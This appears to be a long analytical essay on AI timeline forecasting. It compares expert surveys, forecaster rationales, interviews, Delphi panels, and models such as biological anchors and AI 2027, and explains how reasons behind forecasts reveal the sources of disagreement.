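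Sempere thinks that AI forecasting has mostly not been aimed at informing decisions. The first questions in a tournament on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, asked how many papers on language processing would appear by 2030, what share of the American economy software would make up, and how much performance a dollar would buy in graphics chips. The answers might add to general understanding of the field, but it is hard to name a decision that depends on them. He finds this odd, because modern forecasting began as a way to improve American intelligence reports, which officials use to make decisions. In his experience, studying a topic in depth and writing a report that includes predictions is often more worthwhile for forecasters than producing predictions alone.

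Forecasters A and B show why a decision may depend on the reasons behind a forecast. Suppose a government is considering a limit on the computing power that companies may use to train AI. If A is right and the trend depends on computing power, the limit would give the government more time. If B is right, the limit might achieve very little, unless the missing discovery requires large experiments. The government could also expect more warning under A's view than under B's. Officials who believe A can watch the time horizon and prepare as it approaches 167 hours. If they believe B, they should have a plan ready within four months, because the discovery could come without warning.

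Many decisions need less than this. A student who wonders whether translators will still have work in 2045 mostly needs a probability for that year. Sempere also concedes that questions closer to real decisions, such as whether a particular line of safety research will succeed, might make worse forecasting questions. People may argue for years about whether a research programme has succeeded, whereas papers are easy to count. The fourth premise therefore holds for people who can influence the outcome or have to prepare for it in a particular way, and much less for those who only want to know roughly how long they have.

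Reasons can also show what nobody has considered. Sempere suspects that in AI the right hypothesis is often missing from everyone's list, and he gives the example that observers in general failed to foresee the rise of large language models. If a hundred forecasters all explain their dates by trends in computing power, a reader can see that none has allowed for a war over the factories that make the chips, which the dates alone would not show. Sempere doesn't conclude that people should give up on probabilities, because alternatives such as writing scenarios may depend even more on having thought of the right possibilities.

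### Numbers that work without reasons

One commenter on Schwarz and colleagues' post uses weather and election forecasts to argue that a number with a good enough record is useful on its own. People can decide whether to take an umbrella without asking a weather forecaster to explain her 70% chance of rain. Alexander makes a similar point about Samotsvety, a forecasting team to which Sempere belongs. If Samotsvety puts the chance of a president's impeachment at 17%, an oil trader who uses that figure will do better in the long run than one who guesses, even if she has heard none of the team's arguments.

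The most serious objection to the case is probably that users don't need the assumptions at all. Crowds of forecasters have done very well without sharing their reasons with the people who use their numbers. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* recounts how, from 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the American intelligence community paid five university teams to find the best ways of collecting and combining forecasts on subjects from pandemics to changes of government.

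A forecaster's track record is a reason to trust them only on questions like those in the record. Ben Landau-Taylor, of the research firm Bismarck Analysis, titled a March 2024 essay *Probability Is Not A Substitute For Reasoning*. In another piece, which Schwarz and colleagues quote, he says that forecasting researchers have studied the conditions that make pooled forecasts useful, and that predictions of AGI's arrival are very far from meeting them.

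He bases this on Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). They do say that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to such questions, because forecasters wait too long to learn whether they were right and near-term events that can stand in for distant ones are hard to find. But they propose improving the tournaments rather than abandoning them.

Astral Codex Ten answers the complaint in Landau-Taylor's title by saying that nobody uses probability as a substitute for reasoning. It describes a probability as the result of reasoning, whether that took hundreds of hours or two seconds. It compares citing an expert's probability to saying that climatologists believe in global warming, which isn't an argument but tells people that arguments exist and where to find them. That is a good reply when the expert has written something down. But most ESPAI respondents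 have published nothing about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, so readers can't look up the arguments behind their years.

The evidence that crowds forecast well is also weaker for AI than for other subjects. Schwarz and colleagues report that Metaculus had an average squared error of 0.182 on AI questions and 0.11 on all questions. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. Evidence on long-range forecasts is thin and mixed. Sempere recounts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out, but that in a later study experts did respectably 25 years ahead on slow-moving variables in world politics.

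Numerical forecasts are also easier to score. We can score a forecast of "50% by 2034", but "AI will transform society before long" is too vague to be proved wrong. Because prose is harder to score, a fluent writer with poor judgement may get more credit than she deserves.

However, scoring needs a lot of outcomes. Sempere illustrates this with a catastrophe that has a 2% chance of happening each year. A forecaster who says 0% gets a slightly better score in every year without the catastrophe, and there will usually be decades of those. After 49 such years, the squared errors add up to about 0.02 for a forecaster who always said 2%, and to 0 for one who always said 0%. If the catastrophe happens in the fiftieth year, the totals become 0.98 and 1, so the better forecaster moves narrowly ahead only after half a century.

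Assumptions can often be scored sooner than the dates based on them. A's claim that the time horizon doubles every four months turned out to be wrong within a year, long before her date of 23 months had arrived. B's 3% a month is much harder to test, which is a reason to be less confident in his date. For explanations that contain no numbers, Karger and colleagues propose supplementing accuracy scores with measures based on forecasters' judgements of one another, including how insightful their explanations are. Such measures reward forecasters for impressing their peers, who may share the same mistakes. Researchers have also run experiments on a separate question, whether people who give reasons make more accurate forecasts.

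### What a profession believes

For some purposes only the number matters. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace defends guesses made without a well-supported quantitative model, partly because policy rests on guesses anyway. She also argues that the survey is useful because it shows that some people who work in AI worry that it could end humanity, when people have often taken reassurance from assuming that nobody in the field does.

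Her point about worried researchers holds even if the respondents give no reasons. If a minister believes that all serious AI researchers consider extinction impossible, a median answer of 5% shows that he is wrong about them, even if every respondent made up the figure on the spot. A poll can also correct a minister who thinks that no serious researcher expects HLMI this century. A profession's beliefs can determine which subjects a parliament takes seriously, and only a poll can establish what those beliefs are.

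People may mistake a report about opinion for a measurement of the world. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes this as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares AI researchers, whose probabilities of doom range from zero to more than 99%, to cardiologists looking at the same scans. If the cardiologists' estimates of the chance of heart failure ranged from 0.1% to 99%, nobody would base the patient's treatment on the average. Both pieces are about extinction risk, but a headline such as "AI will outperform humans by 2042" can mislead in the same way.

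Grace would agree with part of this. In the FAQ, she writes that a trustworthy quantitative model, where one exists, is better than a guess. She also thinks the survey should often prompt urgent, dedicated analysis of the issues it raises, rather than action based on its exact numbers. She once remarked that something like Cotra's report seemed more informative about timelines than her own survey and got far less attention. Part of her reasoning was that respondents disagree too much. If three-quarters of them must be completely wrong, she said, it is not much more likely that the last quarter are about right than that nearly everyone is wrong.

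The drawback of dedicated analysis is the time it takes. Schwarz once spent half a day on a question he considered easy, how the US Supreme Court would rule in a free-speech case, and was still improving his models at the end. In a Forecasting Research Institute project built around one big question about AI catastrophe, participants spent an average of 55 hours on 38 questions, or less than an hour and a half on each. If each of the 1,580 people in ESPAI's latest round had spent an extra hour writing down their reasons, the total would have been over nine months of full-time work for one person, and someone would then have had to read all the answers.

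The reader who defended weather forecasts suggests a simpler use for numbers given without reasons. They show where people disagree, and so where it is most worth asking for their reasons.

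## What do forecasters say when they are asked why?

LEAP's organisers ask for a reason with every forecast, on five or six questions a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. Experts earn about $167 per completed survey. In the first three waves, they wrote over 460,000 words of rationales, or about 5,000 rationales averaging 92 words each.

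The best rationales win prizes. People and language models judge them by criteria that the organisers keep secret, so that nobody can write to suit the judges. The organisers also remove panelists who average both under 15 minutes per survey and under ten words per rationale. They removed only two experts for this, so most of the rationales come from people who made at least some effort.

### What fast and slow forecasters write

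For each question, the organisers compare the rationales behind high forecasts with those behind low ones. One question in the first wave was about the general speed of AI progress up to 2030. The organisers at first misreported its answers as probabilities, as titotal explained. Many who expected rapid progress relied on trends. One wrote that METR's time horizon was growing four- to tenfold a year, so systems would do weeks or months of work by the late 2020s. The arithmetic is correct. The best systems managed tasks of roughly two hours in mid-2025, and even fourfold annual growth would raise that to 128 hours, or about three weeks of full-time work, within three years.

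Forecasters who expected slow progress often pointed to physical limits, such as the cost of computing and the energy it needs, or to a shortage of good training data. Others thought that even moderate progress would require a new kind of AI system, and doubted that one would come along soon.

The two camps also disagree about what happens once AI speeds up research. Many fast forecasters expect a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. One skeptic compared this to shipping, where a blockage in the Suez Canal would cost far more than it does today if world trade grew enormously. Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks, and AI does 90 weeks' worth of the work a hundred times faster but can't help with the other ten. The project still takes 10.9 weeks, so it is only about nine times faster. A fast forecaster could reply that companies would then put all their effort into shortening those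 last ten weeks. The two sides differ on how much of the work AI will be unable to speed up.

Some pairs of rationales are less helpful. One expert wrote that the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release gave no grounds for expecting rapid progress over the next five. Another considered the progress of the last three years immense and expected highly autonomous systems within five. Both were judging the same few years and may well have agreed about every test score, so more such data would probably not resolve their disagreement.

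Reasons can also show that a big gap between forecasts comes from a small difference in assumptions. LEAP asked what share of American ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide in 2030. Some high forecasters pointed out that Waymo, the leading operator, was more than doubling every year. The share was 0.27% at the end of 2024, and six annual doublings give

0.27% × 2^6 ≈ 17%

which is close to the median expert's 20%. The median superforecaster said 8%, which implies a doubling about every 15 months. So 12 months or 15 accounts for most of the difference. Low forecasters argued that engineers have to adapt the cars to each region, down to single intersections, and that success in Phoenix doesn't carry over easily to Boston. Anyone who wants to know which side is right can watch how fast Waymo grows in its next few cities.

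### One question in detail

LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert gave 10%, 20% and 60%. Forecasts for 2040 varied widely, and forecasters supported them with quite different kinds of argument.

High forecasters often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Low forecasters mostly left this out, or dismissed it as corporate talk. Many of them started from the historical record instead, in which mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one more solution in the fifteen years to 2040 is

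1 − (24/25)^15 ≈ 46%

with or without AI. The median forecast of 60% therefore only makes sense if AI raises the rate at which such problems get solved, which is what the high forecasters believe.

Many forecasters who gave low probabilities also mentioned the prize's rules, which require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award. They thought this made the 2027 and 2030 dates nearly impossible. A panelist who gave 3% for 2027 for this reason could still believe that AI was about to solve a problem, but someone who saw only the number would think she was skeptical about AI.

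Forecasters also interpreted the words "substantially assist" differently. High forecasters tended to count any real acceleration of human work, while low forecasters required a contribution that people could not have made without AI. Part of the spread therefore comes from how people read the question, which is visible only in the rationales.

Several forecasters who gave low probabilities wrote that AI solved under 10% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath. That was a fair point in 2025, but "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that tier. Forecasters who relied mainly on the old score should now revise their answers substantially, but the new score gives those who relied on the prize rules no reason to change their answers about 2027.

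Rationales can help explain a bad forecast too. In the AI Digest's survey, participants badly underestimated how well AI would do on the hacking benchmark Cybench in 2025. A few dozen of them had given reasons, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* used these to guess what went wrong. Some misjudged how fast AI would improve, remarking that the test was hard instead of extending the existing trend. Many misjudged what AI companies would publish, expecting them to be reluctant to release high scores on a test of hacking.

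### What gets lost in the summary

The experts alone wrote about 5,000 rationales on some sixteen questions, or roughly 300 per question. The main text of the LEAP report condenses the rationales for most questions into a single paragraph each, and an appendix gives longer analyses. The summaries use words such as "many", "several" and "a common sentiment", so a reader can't tell whether an argument came from twenty people or two hundred.

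Sorting by high and low forecasts brings out the arguments that separate the two camps, but it may omit arguments that both accept and the reasons of people in the middle. It also breaks the link between one person's reasons and her number. Somebody who writes that energy is the main bottleneck might mean a delay of two years or thirty. A rationale that mentions something nobody else has thought of is the least likely to be included, because summaries focus on what people have in common.

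In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey wave that included a question on when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that "bullish" was the wrong word for their views, and that the institute's blog post had left out nuance from its full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer. But the complaint is plausible, since the blog post condensed a report that was itself a summary of what forecasters said.

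*The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* describes a more drastic loss. DeepMind and OpenAI have both hired forecasters, and Schwarz and colleagues suppose that the forecasters had very good discussions with the companies' experts. Hardly any of what was said reached the published results.

A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of LEAP liked the summaries of rationales and wanted more work on finding the underlying points of disagreement. The reader also mentioned the University of Chicago's surveys of economists, which cover two or three questions at a time and publish a handful of the answers. That format would work for LEAP too, but whoever chose the answers would have a lot of influence over what readers think the panel believes.

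LEAP's organisers can also compare what one person wrote at different times. When they repeated their question about AI's impact on society by 2040, the average rose only slightly, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that 15% of participants had moved up by more than one level on the scale and 11% had moved down by more than one. To find out why, one would have to compare each person's two rationales.

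### Twenty-five interviews

An interviewer can ask what somebody meant by "energy is the bottleneck", which isn't possible when the answer is typed into a survey's text box. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), Severin Field interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and were semi-structured, which means that Field worked through a fixed list of 14 questions but could follow up on whatever came up. Field often followed up by asking what evidence would change the person's mind.

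The team invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to take part. The team found seven of them by searching for papers with terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI systems will design better AI systems in an accelerating loop. Eight came from workshops at AI conferences. The other ten came through professional contacts and from participants, whom the team asked to suggest people who might disagree with them. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had previously, and nine were academics.

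Field then coded the transcripts, which means he tagged passages that express the same idea and counted how many interviews contained each tag. He wrote the tags himself after reading the transcripts. For the charts that sort people into positions, the team gave Anthropic's model Claude one transcript at a time and asked it to classify the person's view, with "unsure" as an option.

Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most thought it would make every other risk worse by speeding everything up. Seventeen described much the same progression, in which AI first helps programmers, then takes over parts of research projects, and eventually runs whole projects by itself.

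Participants disagreed about what would happen once AI develops AI. In sixteen interviews, participants doubted explosive growth on technical grounds. Fifteen participants distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI would easily come up with ideas but struggle to tell good ones from bad. A forecast based on that view depends on a fairly specific skill, and one participant said he would look for evidence that models were getting better at judging research ideas in fields they had not trained on.

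Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Participants offered several explanations for this difference. People at the companies had watched earlier objections fail one after another, and their managers encouraged them to talk about such scenarios. Academics said their culture rewards criticism, and one thought raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, or that companies need to impress investors. Each explanation could be partly true, but several have nothing to do with whether the path is clear.

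### What a poll of the same 25 people would have shown

Field and colleagues did not ask participants for a year. If they had, the company researchers would probably have given earlier dates than the academics, with a wide spread overall. The participants would have seemed to disagree about everything, and readers would not have learned that they agreed about the next few steps, or where that agreement ended.

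Many interviewees also expected companies to keep systems that can do AI research for their own use, because selling access would help competitors and use up scarce computing power. This expectation affects how people answer other polls, such as LEAP, whose definition of AGI requires a commercially available system. Someone who expects a company to build AGI in 2032 but keep it in-house until 2036 should give LEAP the later date, and readers of the results would not know that she expects the technology four years sooner.

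Some participants gave evidence that others can now check. One company researcher assumed that METR's time horizon would keep doubling about every four months, and guessed that it would reach 40 hours after five more doublings, about 20 months after the interview, or spring 2027. In May 2026, METR's "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, less than one and a half doublings short of 40 hours. Progress seems to be on or ahead of his schedule, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

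The study's weaknesses are mostly in its method. People who have published on recursive self-improvement are more likely than other researchers to think it important, so the 20 out of 25 is weak evidence of what the profession thinks. Even if the sample had been random, that result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 61% to 91%. The interviewer opened by explaining that the study was about AI accelerating AI research, and later asked whether participants had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which that happens. Participants had been thinking about this risk for at least half an hour by the time they discussed risks.

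The counts also need careful reading. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 of the 25 interviews and data in five, but others may see the same limits and simply not have mentioned them. Nobody independently repeated Field's coding, so we can't know how often a second reader would have disagreed with him. The abstract reports that 17 of the 25 expected the most capable systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use, whereas the results section counts ten clear predictions of this among the 20 people who addressed the question, plus six with more nuanced views. The two counts probably differ in what they accept as a prediction, which suggests that coding choices affect the results.

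The split between companies and universities is also hard to reconcile with LEAP, which found almost no differences between its groups of experts. Of its 408 comparisons among computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, only 32 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. But only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry experts worked for one of five leading AI companies, so the group average could easily hide a difference between those companies and everyone else. Field also asked how clear the path to automated research looks, which LEAP's questions did not measure. Settling this would require a larger sample of company researchers answering the same questions as the academics.

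### Listening to people read the question

A less demanding kind of interview, called think-aloud testing, helps before a poll goes out. ESPAI's team used it, asking people to say aloud what they thought each question meant.

Asking volunteers to think aloud as they answer can reveal misunderstandings that don't show up in a finished dataset. If a volunteer reads the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and says "so, writing code, translating, that sort of thing", she has forgotten about surgery and plumbing, and her date will be too early for the event the question describes. A dozen such sessions with people who answer both the question about tasks and the one about occupations might do more than another thousand responses to explain why the dates for the two questions are decades apart.

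LEAP's organisers had to drop a question about the use of AI in school lessons from their analysis because so many people had misinterpreted it. Asking a few volunteers to think aloud as they answered the questions in advance might have revealed this problem, as well as the two readings of "substantially assist".

The method is limited because people read more carefully when they know someone is listening. Organisers can also learn from it how people understand a question, but not whether their reasons for the answer are good.

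### Rounds of anonymous argument

In the methods described so far, forecasters give their reasons only to an organiser. In a Delphi panel, they also see one another's reasons. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method in the 1950s. In each round, experts answer a question separately and explain their answers. An organiser then circulates the answers and reasons without names, and everyone may revise their answers. The panel usually stops after two or three rounds, or when the answers settle.

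Participants are anonymous so that a junior researcher can contradict a famous one, and the famous one can change his mind without embarrassment. Circulating their reasons lets the whole group learn facts that only one member knew.

In an invented example, five experts estimate how many years it will take before AI can run a research project alone. They answer 3, 5, 6, 8 and 25, so the median is 6. The person who said 25 explains that the necessary chips would require factories that nobody has started to build. The person who said 3 explains that her laboratory already does most of this. After reading both explanations, the five answer 4, 6, 8, 9 and 15. The median rises to 8, and the range halves from 22 years to 11.

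The forecasters may have changed their answers because four learned something about chip factories and one learned something about laboratories, or because nobody wanted to be the odd one out. The forecasts would be the same in both cases, so only the second round of reasons can be used to distinguish them. If those who moved later write about factories, they were probably persuaded. If they write that they have moved closer to the group, the panel agrees more but is no better informed.

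MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran a three-round panel of 272 experts in late 2025. It shows that such a panel is feasible on a large scale. But the panel covered the risks of AI, not the date of any milestone, so it doesn't show whether reading each other's reasons would change experts' timelines.

LEAP is a bit like a slow Delphi panel. Its organisers publish the forecasts with summaries of the reasons, so panelists can compare themselves with the others before a question is repeated. When the organisers repeated the question about AI's impact on society, the gap between the average expert and the average superforecaster had shrunk from 0.36 levels to 0.17. Both groups had seen the same nine months of AI progress, which may fully explain the change. But some superforecasters may also have been persuaded by what the experts wrote in the first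 wave, in which case the two groups' answers are no longer fully independent.

### Asking about causes directly

Organisers who already know which reasons matter can ask about them directly. The answers are then easy to count, and nobody has to summarise thousands of comments.

The 2016 ESPAI asked some participants how far they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, and why. It also asked how much less past progress there would have been if one input, such as researchers' effort or the fall in the cost of computing, had been half as great. The answers give some idea of which forecasters should change their dates when companies build very large data centres.

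Other surveys ask whether today's methods are enough to produce AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research. Seventy-six percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In the more recent Cybernews poll, only about half said that AGI needs a breakthrough.

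The two questions differ and the polls had different respondents, so the results don't establish that researchers have become more optimistic about current methods. A person can believe that scaling alone will fail and still expect ordinary improvements, such as better training or longer memory, to make up the difference without any breakthrough.

Neither result implies a late date, because someone who thinks an idea is missing may expect someone to find it soon. To show how people's reasons relate to their dates, a survey would have to ask each person for both and report the answers together.

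Ready-made options also limit respondents to causes that the organisers have thought of. LEAP found a good way round this in its first two waves. In the first, the organisers asked panelists an open question about the main cognitive limitations of AI systems. They used the answers to draw up a list that included made-up facts, shallow reasoning outside mathematics and coding, and the lack of long-term memory. In the second, they asked what share of the panel would still consider each one a serious limitation at the end of 2030. This let the organisers count reasons that the experts had supplied themselves. They will also be able to check the forecasts in a few years.

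## What happens when a forecast is broken into parts?

A researcher who gives AI's lack of long-term memory as the reason for a late date hasn't said how many years it adds. Breaking the forecast into parts requires her to estimate several quantities separately and combine them by a stated rule. A critic can then change one estimate and see how far the date moves.

### Two answers and a formula

ESPAI contains a very small decomposition, the projection that Grace and colleagues made from researchers' years in their area of AI and the share of the distance to human level it had covered in that time. If the answers are T years and a fraction f, and the area keeps moving at the same speed, the remaining wait in years is

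T × (1 − f) ÷ f

Someone who has worked in an area for eight years and thinks it has come 30% of the way would project another 8 × 0.7 ÷ 0.3 years, or about 19 years. That happens to be the median projection from the 2023 survey.

The result depends heavily on f. If the same researcher had said 20%, the formula would have given 32 years, and if she had said 40%, it would have given 12. Few people who worked on machine translation, for example, could say confidently whether it came 20% or 40% of the way to human level during that time. The formula still relies on a guess, but the guess is about progress the researcher has watched, and a colleague in the same area can dispute it.

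The rule also assumes constant speed, although most respondents thought that progress in their area had sped up. Suppose the researcher's area covered 10 of its 30 percentage points in her first four years and 20 in the next four. At the recent speed, the remaining 70 points would take 14 years. If the speed keeps doubling every four years, they would take five and a half. Her answers to the two questions are the same in every case, so the estimates of 19, 14 and five and a half years differ only because of the rule. A rule that made the last stretch the hardest would give a later date than any of these.

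Each projection also covers only one area, whereas the date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) depends on the slowest area. Half of the projections are longer than the median of 19 years. Taken at face value, they imply that HLMI will take a good deal longer than the 24 years respondents gave when asked about it directly.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report uses a longer chain of the same kind. Her milestone was transformative AI, software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The date when somebody can afford to train it depends on how much computation the training takes, how fast computation gets cheaper, and how much a company or government will spend on a single training run.

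Cotra estimated the computation needed by comparing the training of an AI system with processes in biology, which is why people call the model "biological anchors". One anchor is the computation a human brain performs while growing up, roughly 10^24 operations. Another, at the high end, is all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution, roughly 10^41. Because the anchors are so far apart, she spread her probability over a wide range of requirements.

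An invented example shows how the chain produces a date. Suppose that, with today's algorithms, transformative AI would take a million times as much computation as the largest training run so far. A million is about 2^20, so 20 doublings are missing. Spending doubles every two years, which supplies 0.5 doublings a year. The price of computation halves every two and a half years, which supplies another 0.4, and better algorithms halve the amount needed at the same rate, for another 0.4. The wait is then

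20 ÷ (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4) ≈ 15 years

If investors lose patience and spending stops growing, the wait becomes 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25 years. If the task needs a thousand times more computation than assumed, that adds ten doublings, but it lengthens the wait by only about eight years, to 23, as long as the growth continues. A critic who thinks the growth can't last should probably challenge the spending forecast before the biological estimate of how much computation is needed.

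### Other forecasters' numbers in Cotra's model

Once a model has separate inputs, other people can supply their own estimates for them. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked for four months on questions about catastrophes. Some of the questions covered inputs to Cotra's model. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports the results of putting the superforecasters' median answers into the model while keeping Cotra's range for the computation needed.

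The last row of the table comes from asking the superforecasters directly whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model with her own inputs | 8% | 46% | 78% |
| Cotra's model with superforecasters' inputs | 3% | 20% | 61% |
| Superforecasters on Bostrom affirming AGI | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |

The first two rows use the same computation requirement, so the probability by 2050 falls from 46% to 20% entirely because of the inputs that the analysts replaced. If Cotra and the superforecasters had published only dates, readers would have known that they disagreed, but not that they would still disagree widely if everyone accepted Cotra's view of how much computation is necessary. The exercise doesn't show what the superforecasters think about the requirement.

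The superforecasters' inputs imply a median year of about 2080 for transformative AI. When asked directly in the tournament for the date of "advanced AI", superforecasters said 2060 and experts said 2046. The superforecasters' two dates can be consistent because they refer to different milestones. Advanced AI meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against a determined questioner, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a particular Atari game. A system could do all this without causing anything like an industrial revolution. The experts' 2046 can't be compared with 2080, because the analysts calculated 2080 from superforecasters' inputs alone.

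A follow-up survey came closer to asking about the same event. It defined the arrival of transformative AI as a year in which AI makes the world economy more than 15% larger than in any earlier year. The median superforecaster who responded gave this a 3.8% chance by 2070, but the inputs the same group had given in the tournament implied about 35%.

Hadshar warns against treating the 35% as the superforecasters' real opinion, because they supplied only some of the model's inputs and never endorsed the rest. The warning is right, but a ninefold gap is still worth investigating. Some superforecasters may think that transformative AI needs far more computation than Cotra allowed. Others may think that somebody could afford to train it and still not know how, or that it could arrive without making the economy grow by 15% in a year. Each of these would be a reason for the low direct answer, and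 a single follow-up question could have distinguished them. Some may also never have compared their views on chips and spending with their views on growth.

The direct answers are also a flawed standard for judging the model. In the same follow-up survey, the superforecasters' median probability for growth of this size was 3% by 2100, lower than the 3.8% by 2070. Assuming the same 78 people answered both questions, at least some of them must have given 2100 a lower probability than 2070, which is inconsistent because growth that occurs by 2070 has also occurred by 2100.

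### What a critic found in the AI 2027 model

The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 with a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder". The model had two versions, with median dates of 2027 and 2028. One extrapolated METR's time horizon until it reached the task length such a coder would need to handle. The other estimated when AI would reach the top score on the machine-learning benchmark RE-Bench, then added time for each gap between doing well on a benchmark and doing the job.

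titotal, who later found the error in LEAP's first report, went through the calculations. The most important objection concerned the shape of the time-horizon curve. The authors had given a 45% chance that the horizon would grow faster than exponentially, even before counting any help from AI in research. titotal argued that no data supported the particular curve they used for this.

The shape matters a great deal. Suppose the horizon has to double ten times and the first doubling takes five months. With constant doubling times, the wait is 50 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it is

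5 × (1 − 0.9^10) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 33 months

and by month 50 the horizon has become infinite. A curve like this also makes the starting point matter much less. If today's systems were 32 times worse, so that the horizon had to double fifteen times, constant doubling would add 25 months to the wait, while the accelerating curve would add only seven. A reader who trusts METR's measurements might not realise how little they contribute to the date in that case.

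Lifland answered for himself and Kokotajlo. He agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but found titotal's alternative less plausible. He also thought that leaving out an important factor for lack of data would make the model worse. He argued that long tasks may require much the same skills as very long ones, so going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks could be easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks.

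Lifland did concede that a graph the team had posted on social media did not represent a typical run of the model, and he promised to fix this in future. titotal had shown that the forecast for RE-Bench scores didn't fit with the forecast for time horizons, and Lifland agreed that it might be best to drop RE-Bench. He also agreed to remove one of the arguments for faster-than-exponential growth, and to make clear that the team had adjusted its RE-Bench dates by judgement after fitting a curve to the data. The project paid titotal $500.

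Lifland at first expected the corrections to leave his overall view roughly unchanged, but later said they might move his median significantly. In July 2025 he moved his median year for AGI from 2031 to 2033, citing the corrections and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down.

If the team had published only "2027", titotal could only have called it too early, and the team could only have replied that it wasn't. The mismatch between the two benchmark forecasts could be noticed only because the team had written both down. Lifland could also accept several corrections while still defending the conclusion, so readers could see where he and titotal still disagreed.

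Lifland has recorded his reasons for each revision of the date when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive work:

| When | Median year | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of the model gave shorter timelines than he expected, and RE-Bench scores were higher than he would have guessed |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished model gave 2027 and 2028 for superhuman coders |
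| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Intermediate results from a new model |

AI systems became a good deal more capable over these eleven months, yet his date moved later by three years. His reasons show that much of this shift came from changes to the modelling. A reader who saw only the years might conclude that progress had been disappointing.

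### New inputs and new dates

The new model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, appeared at the end of 2025. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, which exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, in large part because it used a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point.

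Hardly any data existed on this speed-up. In a discussion of the new model at the AI Futures Project, one author was eager for real measurements to compare with the model's predictions.

In the meantime the team revised other inputs. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives four main reasons why, in April, the team moved its forecasts to earlier dates. They had switched to METR's revised measurements and added three newly evaluated models. They now thought that the time horizon was doubling every 4 months (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 months (Lifland), down from their earlier estimate of 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one, at an 80% success rate, because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

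A reader can work out roughly how much each of Kokotajlo's changes matters. The best system at the time had an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, and a year of work is about 2,000 hours. With constant doubling times, the waits are:

| Doubling time | Horizon needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 66 months |
| 4 months | 3 years | 48 months |
| 4 months | 1 year | 42 months |

The faster doubling shortens the wait by 18 months, and the lower requirement shortens it by another six. Someone who was less impressed by Opus 4.6 can restore the three-year requirement, which adds back only those six months. Kokotajlo's actual median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's new date is more than a year before the earliest date in the table, autumn 2029, because his model lets growth speed up.

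This revision uses Opus 4.6 twice, as one of the new measurements that support the faster doubling and as the reason for the lower requirement. Using it twice could be legitimate, since a system may be more useful than its measured horizon suggests. But a single impressive model can easily move several inputs in the same direction, and a forecaster who adjusts them one at a time may not notice how much the model has affected the forecast overall.

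By August the team had largely lost confidence in the time horizon as an input. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) calls the measure's weaknesses "huge". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and people disagree strongly about how far the horizon's growth will depart from an exponential. The team now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

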